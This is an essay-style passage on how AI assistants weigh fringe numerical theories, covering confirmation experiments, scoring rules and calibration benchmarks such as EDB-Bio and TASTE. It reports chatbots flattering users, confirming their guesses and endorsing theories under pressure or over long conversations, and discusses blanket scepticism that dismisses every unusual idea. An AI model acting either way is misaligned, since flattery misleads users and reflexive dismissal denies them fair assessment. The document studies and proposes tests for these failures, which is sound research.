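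The experiment used a game in which players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guess the rule behind them. The correct rule was that all three numbers are even. A player might guess "even numbers that go up by two" and get 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot. If the game uses even numbers up to 100, only 48 sequences fit the player's rule, but 125,000 fit the correct one. A player who thinks the chatbot picked the sequence at random from those that fit the true rule should therefore multiply the odds of the wrong rule over the right one by about 2,600. If the chatbot picked the sequence because it fitted the guess, it is no evidence for either rule over the other.

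In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. Among those whose chatbot drew on a list of random even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule. Only 5.9 percent found it with the normal chatbot, no better than the 8.4 percent with a chatbot told to confirm every guess. The normal chatbot also raised players' confidence about as much as the confirming one. More people in the random-number group left before giving a final confidence rating, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in discovery.

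The equivalent for the shell theory would be a request for more signs of shells. An assistant that looks for formulas in π that match other constants will find some by chance. Each match may make the user more confident, even though the assistant found it only because it was searching.

Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) reports the view of Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, that chatbots deep in a long conversation can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory. The findings of Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason: if a model treats whatever is in the conversation as information, its earlier endorsements of a theory may make it more likely to endorse the theory again. This is a guess, because they tested single statements and brief challenges, not exchanges that lasted for weeks.

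### The conditions that matter most

A leading model asked in a new conversation whether 4π³ + π² + π is the true value of 1/α will probably give a sound answer, since GPT-5.1 could already do so in 2025. The best evidence of what goes wrong comes from experiments that changed the instructions or documents but not the model. Telling GPT-5.1 to trust ten fringe papers lowered its marks from 6 or more to 0 or 1. Telling Codex to argue for a claim reduced the share of papers that abandoned the claim from about half to 7 percent. The user with the shell theory can avoid giving either instruction by asking for an assessment before a paper and labelling the notes on shells as claims to test.

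The evidence about long conversations is weaker because it consists mainly of cases like Brooks's, in which length, flattery and the user's commitment all increased together. An experiment could separate them by giving the same theory to the same model at the start of a conversation and again after a hundred friendly messages about something else.

Newer models may do better. None of these studies of deference or praise included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two models that did best on the unpublished physics problems. Astra defended its answers against the experts, which is encouraging, but those answers came from calculations with a definite result, and nobody was hoping for a particular outcome.

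The tests also do little to detect excessive scepticism. Every claim in *PseudoBench* was absurd, and the correct answer to all five questions about α was some form of "no" or "not yet". A model that rejected every unusual idea would have done well on both, even though it would also have rejected Balmer's formula in 1885.

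## Measuring and training calibrated judgement

To distinguish an assistant that examines each theory from one that rejects them all, a tester must ask both for probabilities and score those probabilities against the truth.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common score in 1950. For a claim to which an assistant gives probability p, it is

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

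where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The tester averages this over all the claims, and lower is better.

Suppose an assistant privately believes that a theory has a 5 percent chance of being right. The table gives its expected score for various answers, along with its expected score under a simpler rule, the absolute difference between p and the outcome.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
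|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.7700 | 0.860 |

Under the Brier score, the honest answer does best. If the assistant's real belief is q, its expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

so any departure from q makes the score worse by the square of the departure. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance isn't proper, since its best answer here is 0 percent. A developer who trained an assistant on it would be teaching the assistant to dismiss anything it thought unlikely.

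The Brier score barely penalizes an assistant for giving zero probability to an unlikely theory such as the shell theory. If the theory's real chance is 1 in 1,000, saying zero instead adds only one millionth to the expected loss. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper but much stricter here, because an assistant that gives zero to a true claim gets an infinite penalty.

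### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two assistants judge the same 100 claims, half of them true. The first gives every claim a 50 percent chance of being true. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but its answers don't help a user tell which claims are true. The second gives 2 percent to every true claim and 1 percent to every false one. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its Brier score is 0.48, which is much worse. A user could correct the second assistant's answers by reading 2 percent as "true" and 1 percent as "false". No such correction would work for the first, because it gives every claim the same probability.

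The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for the constant answer and 1 for the assistant with perfect ranking. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Murphy called the first two terms reliability and resolution. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the share of true claims and is 0.25 when half are true. For the assistant that said 1 and 2 percent, the formula gives 0.48 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.48.

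### EDB-Bio

The largest test of this skill on scientific evidence is EDB-Bio, a biology benchmark introduced in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). It uses 96,000 hypotheses that experimenters had already tested, plus 6,000 more for the final test. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. Hypotheses in the other two subject areas concern genes that cancer cells need to grow and genetic variants linked to human traits.

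The model is given up to 16 related results, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, but not the experiment that settles the hypothesis. It has to state the probability that the hypothesis is true. Biologists ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and the evidence pools include unrelated results as distractors. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a constant answer of 50 percent scores 0.25.

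Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as released. They also trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, and called the resulting models Ibis0. To train the two versions that answer in words, they had the model write several answers to each question. The reward for each answer was 1 minus its Brier score, and training reinforced the answers whose reward was above the group's average. They trained a third version, the classifier, on the logarithmic score, and it outputs a single number instead of text.

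| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, untrained | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

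The calibration error in this table is the average gap between a stated probability and how often hypotheses given that probability were true. Both leading models ranked the hypotheses well above chance but still scored worse than answering 50 percent for every hypothesis. Under Murphy's decomposition, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.043 from discrimination and lost 0.083 to poor calibration. With the same ranking and perfect calibration, it would have scored about 0.21.

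The models were underconfident, meaning they gave the hypotheses probabilities that were too low, and the way the test was built may be part of the reason. Only about 9 percent of all measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, but Igoe and colleagues raised the share of true hypotheses to half. A model that knew how rare such effects are would look underconfident on this set and might do better outside it. The trait data also suggest this, since positive results are plentiful there and Opus 5 had a calibration error of only 0.079 and a Brier score of 0.202. But telling the models to start from 50 percent improved calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so the unusual base rate can't be the whole explanation.

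To test whether the training carried over, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two subject areas and tested it on the third. It kept between 58 and 86 percent of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. On the unseen subject, it beat a constant prediction of 50 percent in only one case out of three. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over because all three areas have the same share of true hypotheses. A model that learned to expect about half of all hypotheses to be true would give too much credence to theories built on powers of π.

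### Overreacting to single results

EDB-Bio also shows how much each new result changes a model's estimate. The model restates its probability after every piece of evidence, and the change gives the weight of evidence in decibans (tenths of a ban).

Suppose we collect every case where a model raised its odds on a hypothesis by 10 decibans, a factor of ten, from about the same starting point. If its updates are the right size, the odds that those hypotheses are true should be ten times those of similar hypotheses whose odds it hardly changed. Igoe and colleagues plot the actual change against the stated change and measure the slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if the model overreacts.

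Every model had a slope below 1. Untrained Qwen3, answering directly, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0 answering directly reached 0.89, the only result statistically compatible with 1, and the two leading models fell in between. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of just 0.41. When it moves from even odds to 91 percent, the evidence typically justifies only about 72 percent. Some of the apparent overreaction is random variation, because a model that answers in words can give a slightly different number each time. This doesn't affect the classifier's slope, because the classifier always gives the same number for the same input.

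A model can overreact to each result and still move too little overall, because large jumps in opposite directions can cancel out. Over 16 pieces of evidence, Opus 5 moved only 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, the least of any model.

Igoe and colleagues then gave models one supporting and one refuting result together, and compared the weight given to the pair with the sum of the weights given to each result alone. For untrained Qwen3, these differed by 7.5 decibans. Training reduced the difference to below 1 deciban for the versions that answer in words, but the classifier was still off by 4.2 decibans and gave extra weight to whichever result came first.

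Someone with a shell theory usually presents matches one at a time, starting with the best. An assistant with these habits would raise its confidence sharply on seeing 4π³ + π² + π, and again on seeing 6π⁵. But nobody has measured the slope for numerical theories. The models in EDB-Bio were weighing real experiments and did not have to account for how many others someone had tried and left out.

### Judging research before the results exist

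An assistant also has to judge which theories are worth someone's time, and often there is no outcome to score that judgement against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose between proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal.

At first the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 percent among the revised judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77 percent.

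The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and the worst did so about 41 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points, so nearly all the models are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

Some of the errors had simple causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An assistant might likewise credit the shell theory for answering its own question neatly.

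TASTE measures agreement with researchers, so a model that copies any prejudice they share will score well. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would recognise a real law that experts found distasteful, which is the hard case for numerical theories.

Models seem to do better when they can see the results of their experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on eight problems in AI research while a separate program ran them and reported the outcomes. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the best expert's score with less than half the computing, although the uncertainty range runs from barely better to four times better. So a model that can't reliably pick the best idea on paper may still be good at finding it through experiments. That favours giving the assistant a quick way to test the shell theory over asking for its opinion of the theory.

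In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments and predicted whether each would reach a threshold they had set themselves. Their predictions beat a base rate but were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the source paper and the written plan. A user therefore loses little by getting the probability from a new conversation.

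### Naming the result that would refute you

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Lit2Test, a benchmark in which a model reads four related papers and writes a proposal with six fixed parts: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, a minimal test, the deciding measurement, the result that would support the hypothesis, and the result that would refute it. Four models wrote proposals for 200 sets of papers. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the proposals in pairs without being told which model wrote each one. It judged each pair in both orders and gave the same verdict both times for 950 of the 1,200 pairs.

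GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The refuting result hardly ever decided a judgement, because all four models could write an acceptable one. In a closer look at 180 judgements, the judge saw a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and that difference alone decided one. When Wang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the refuting result, the intact proposal won all 40 comparisons, so the judge was not ignoring it.

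An assistant working on the shell theory can almost certainly produce the sentence "if the predicted muon-to-electron mass ratio is off by more than a tenth of a percent, the theory is wrong." That makes the theory testable but doesn't change how likely it is to be true. Wang and colleagues also found that requiring proposals to state a refuting result made them easier to check but no better. Nobody ran the proposed tests, so Lit2Test can't show whether the models chose tests that false hypotheses would fail.

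### A proposed test set for numerical theories

None of these benchmarks tests the skill an assistant needs here, which is estimating the chance that a law lies behind a formula that fits. The numbers in the design proposed below are illustrative unless they come from a named source or a historical case.

To make a spurious formula, a program draws a random number to serve as a constant, assigns it a measurement uncertainty, and searches thousands of formulas for one that fits. A language model then writes up that formula as a user's theory. Because the constant was random, no law lies behind the formula. The program also records how many formulas it tried. Some items include that record, some include a user's vague recollection of it, and some include neither.

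**Planted laws.** Another program generates a small world with a hidden rule. Suppose the ratio of the nth particle's mass to the first's is n√n, increased by 0.1% by an effect the user doesn't know about. The user has measured ratios of 2.831 and 5.201 for the second and third particles and proposes 2√2 and 3√3, which are 2.828 and 5.196. If the measurements are precise, both formulas fail by many sigma as exact laws. But the n√n rule is still approximately right, and it predicts a ratio near 8 for the fourth particle. An assistant that stops at the sigma calculation will miss the rule, just as a strict referee would have missed Prout's hypothesis.

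Each planted law gets a spurious twin with formulas of the same length and accuracy. Sometimes the twins will look identical until a new measurement arrives, and then the right answer is a probability somewhere in between. Because the designer knows how the program works, that probability can be calculated. Suppose that one world in 20 has a law, a lawful world always produces a match this good, and a search in a lawless world produces one in 10 cases. The odds are then

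(1/19) × 10 = 10/19

or about 34 percent. If the theory next passes a test that chance would pass once in 100 times, the probability rises to 98 percent. The tester can compare the assistant's answers with 34 and 98 directly, which takes far fewer cases than waiting to see how often its claims come true. Revealing the evidence in steps also allows the tester to calculate the slope that Igoe and colleagues used.

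**Historical cases** use real data as they stood at the time, with names removed. The assistant might see Balmer's four wavelengths, described as signals from an unknown source and multiplied by an arbitrary factor. His formula can still fit them because its common factor was fitted to the data. The assistant would also see Wyler's formula with the 1969 measurement of the fine-structure constant.

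Labelling such cases "real" or "spurious" invites disagreement. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an astronomy pilot in which a non-expert and a professional team labelled the same 90 items from abstracts. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, partly because they had different ideas of what counts as "substantially resolved". Two leading models agreed with each other three times as well as the humans did, but this may only mean that the models share the same habits. Questions with definite answers are safer. One is whether a formula will match the next five spectral lines to within a tenth of a percent, as Balmer's did. Another is whether it will still be within three sigma after two more revisions of the constants; Wyler's was about 15 sigma out by 1986.

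Every claim appears in three framings with identical evidence. In the first, the user is warm, grateful and sure that they and the assistant are making a historic discovery. The second is neutral. In the third, the user says that a crank sent the claim in and asks why it's rubbish. The assistant should give the same probability in all three.

### Metrics and a worked example

The main score would be the Brier score, with the logarithmic score added for very small probabilities. The following example shows why neither is enough alone. Suppose a test has 1,000 claims, ten of them real, and any probability above 25 percent counts as an endorsement. The last column gives the Brier score recalculated with equal total weight on the real and spurious claims.

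| Assistant's answers | Brier score | Spurious claims endorsed | Real laws missed | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.8020 | 100% | 0% | 0.410 |
| 0% for every claim | 0.0100 | 0% | 100% | 0.500 |
| 1% for every claim | 0.0099 | 0% | 100% | 0.490 |
| 40% for 20 claims, 0.2% for the rest | 0.0068 | 1.2% | 20% | 0.245 |
| 80% for the same 20, 5% for the rest | 0.0123 | 1.2% | 20% | 0.111 |

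In the last two rows, eight of the 20 favoured claims are real. The blanket sceptic, who gives every claim a probability of 0 percent, gets a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent. It is better than the score of the assistant in the last row, which picked out eight of the ten real laws but was too confident. The sceptic's failure shows up only in the column of missed laws.

Weighting the two groups equally creates a different distortion. It gives the sceptic a worse score than an assistant that praises everything, and the overconfident assistant a better score than the calibrated one. Equal weights treat half of the claims as real, but the calibrated assistant had assumed that one in a hundred was. If it had known the new share, it would have raised its 40 percent answers to 98.5 percent and its 0.2 percent answers to 17 percent, and scored 0.089, the best in the column. A tester should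 therefore tell the assistant the share of real claims in each test, vary that share, and report both error rates next to the Brier score.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of logical fallacies, is a good example of how to measure shift under pressure. It first checks that a model knows the right answer, then that the model doesn't give way to a bare false statement. It then presents up to three fallacious arguments, repeating the question after each one. The score is the share of these initially sound answers that the model keeps, so ignorance isn't counted as giving in to pressure.

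The numerical version would use probabilities and measure the shift in decibans. If a user's third complaint moves an assistant's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the change is less than two percentage points and would hardly change the Brier score. But the odds have risen twentyfold, or 13 decibans, with no new evidence. A matching set of conversations would test for stubbornness. In these, the user presents evidence that warrants a shift, such as a successful prediction, and the assistant should move by the calculated amount.

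### Memorised history, cranky prose and the missing base rate

Historical cases are the weakest part of the design because the history is in the models' training data. A language model would recognise Balmer's four fractions under any disguise. The tester can ask the model in a separate conversation where the data come from, and report recognised cases separately. There are also too few historical cases to measure calibration. Even with 20, a success rate near one half would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Historical cases are best kept out of training and used as a final check that skill on invented worlds carries over to real ones.

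Generated test items can also leak into training data. In EDB-Bio's trait data, 53 percent of the results that settled test hypotheses had appeared in the training evidence. Igoe and colleagues removed these cases and found that the trained models' average Brier scores changed by no more than 0.005, so the leakage had little effect. For numerical theories, the tester can generate new worlds for every test. The tester should also keep whole types of rule out of training, because EDB-Bio gives little reason to expect that discrimination will carry over to unfamiliar types.

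The assistant may also learn to recognise cranks instead of bad evidence. If the spurious items mention sacred geometry in capital letters and the planted laws read like journal abstracts, a model can score well without looking at the numbers. It would then dismiss real clues from users who write like cranks. The same program should therefore write up both twins in each pair, using the same range of styles. As a check, the tester can delete all the numbers and train a simple word-counting program to guess which theories are real. If the program does better than chance, the wording still differs between the real and spurious theories.

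Training on expert approval carries a similar risk. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained a model on scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. In biology and social science, the model picked which of two items a scientist had rated higher 62 to 69 percent of the time. That was better than the scientists' agreement with one another, and the best existing models of this type performed at roughly chance. But the model learned what scientists approve of, and many would have disapproved of Balmer's arithmetic. Baig and colleagues saw this on a small scale when models given examples of researchers' choices often picked up which techniques a particular researcher liked.

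Nobody knows what share of users' theories contain a real law, so an assistant that is perfectly calibrated on a test where one claim in 100 is real can still be badly wrong in use. At that base rate, the 40 percent in the example corresponds to a Bayes factor of 66. If only one in 10,000 users' theories is right, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.7 percent.

For this reason, the assistant should state the prior odds and the Bayes factor separately, and the tester should score them separately. The invented worlds can then teach the assistant to judge the Bayes factor, and developers can change the prior later without retraining. Developers could also begin to measure the prior by collecting frozen predictions from users' theories, with the users' consent. If 3,000 such predictions all failed, and real laws would have passed, the share of real laws among such theories would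 very likely be below 1 in 1,000.

### Training, prompts and tools

The easiest remedy is to prompt the assistant to ask about failed attempts, state the prior and give a number, but the evidence for prompts is mixed. In EDB-Bio, giving models the right starting point made them somewhat worse at ranking hypotheses. Most models did better on TASTE with the researchers' scoring guide, but they still focused on the question they were instructed to set aside. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy can also make a model less responsive to valid corrections.

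Calculation tools fix a different part of the problem, and more reliably than training on Brier scores could. A program can subtract the measured inverse fine-structure constant from 4π³ + π² + π, divide by the measurement uncertainty, and find that the formula misses by 14,500 sigma. It can also count the members of a family of formulas, or run the same search on random constants.

In EDB-Bio, Igoe and colleagues had models choose which of 16 hidden results to reveal next. The trained model, Ibis0, was well calibrated, but when simply asked to choose, it did no better than the other prompted models. Its probabilities became useful when a program used them to calculate how much each result could be expected to reduce the uncertainty. The first result chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, against at most 0.062 for any prompted model and 0.023 for a random choice.

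Developers could also correct the probabilities afterwards with a fixed formula, for example one that turns every "10 percent" into "30 percent". In EDB-Bio, this brought calibration close to that of the trained models. The method requires a set of claims with known answers, and it can't improve the assistant's ranking of claims. If the assistant gives the shell theory and Balmer's formula the same probability, they will still have the same probability after the correction.

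Training can then focus on the judgements that a program can't make, such as how many other formulas a user would have accepted, or whether a mechanism could have produced any answer. Invented worlds could supply as many examples as EDB-Bio had, at little cost. The final estimate may not need longer reasoning, since the version of Ibis0 that answered directly did slightly better than the one that reasoned first. That result may not apply here, though, because judging a formula involves calculation and EDB-Bio mostly didn't.

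If nearly all the training claims are spurious, the Brier score barely rewards the model for distinguishing a probability of 0 from one of 1 in 1,000. Developers could use the logarithmic score instead, or train on sets with many planted laws and always state what share of the claims they make up. The second option also teaches the model to adjust to a new base rate, so I expect it to work better in use, but this would have to be tested.

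The experiment would compare five versions of one model on the same unseen worlds: the plain model, and the model with a prompt, with tools, with training, and with both training and tools. I suspect that tools would remove most of the false endorsements, and that training would matter mainly for real laws that a quick calculation seems to refute.
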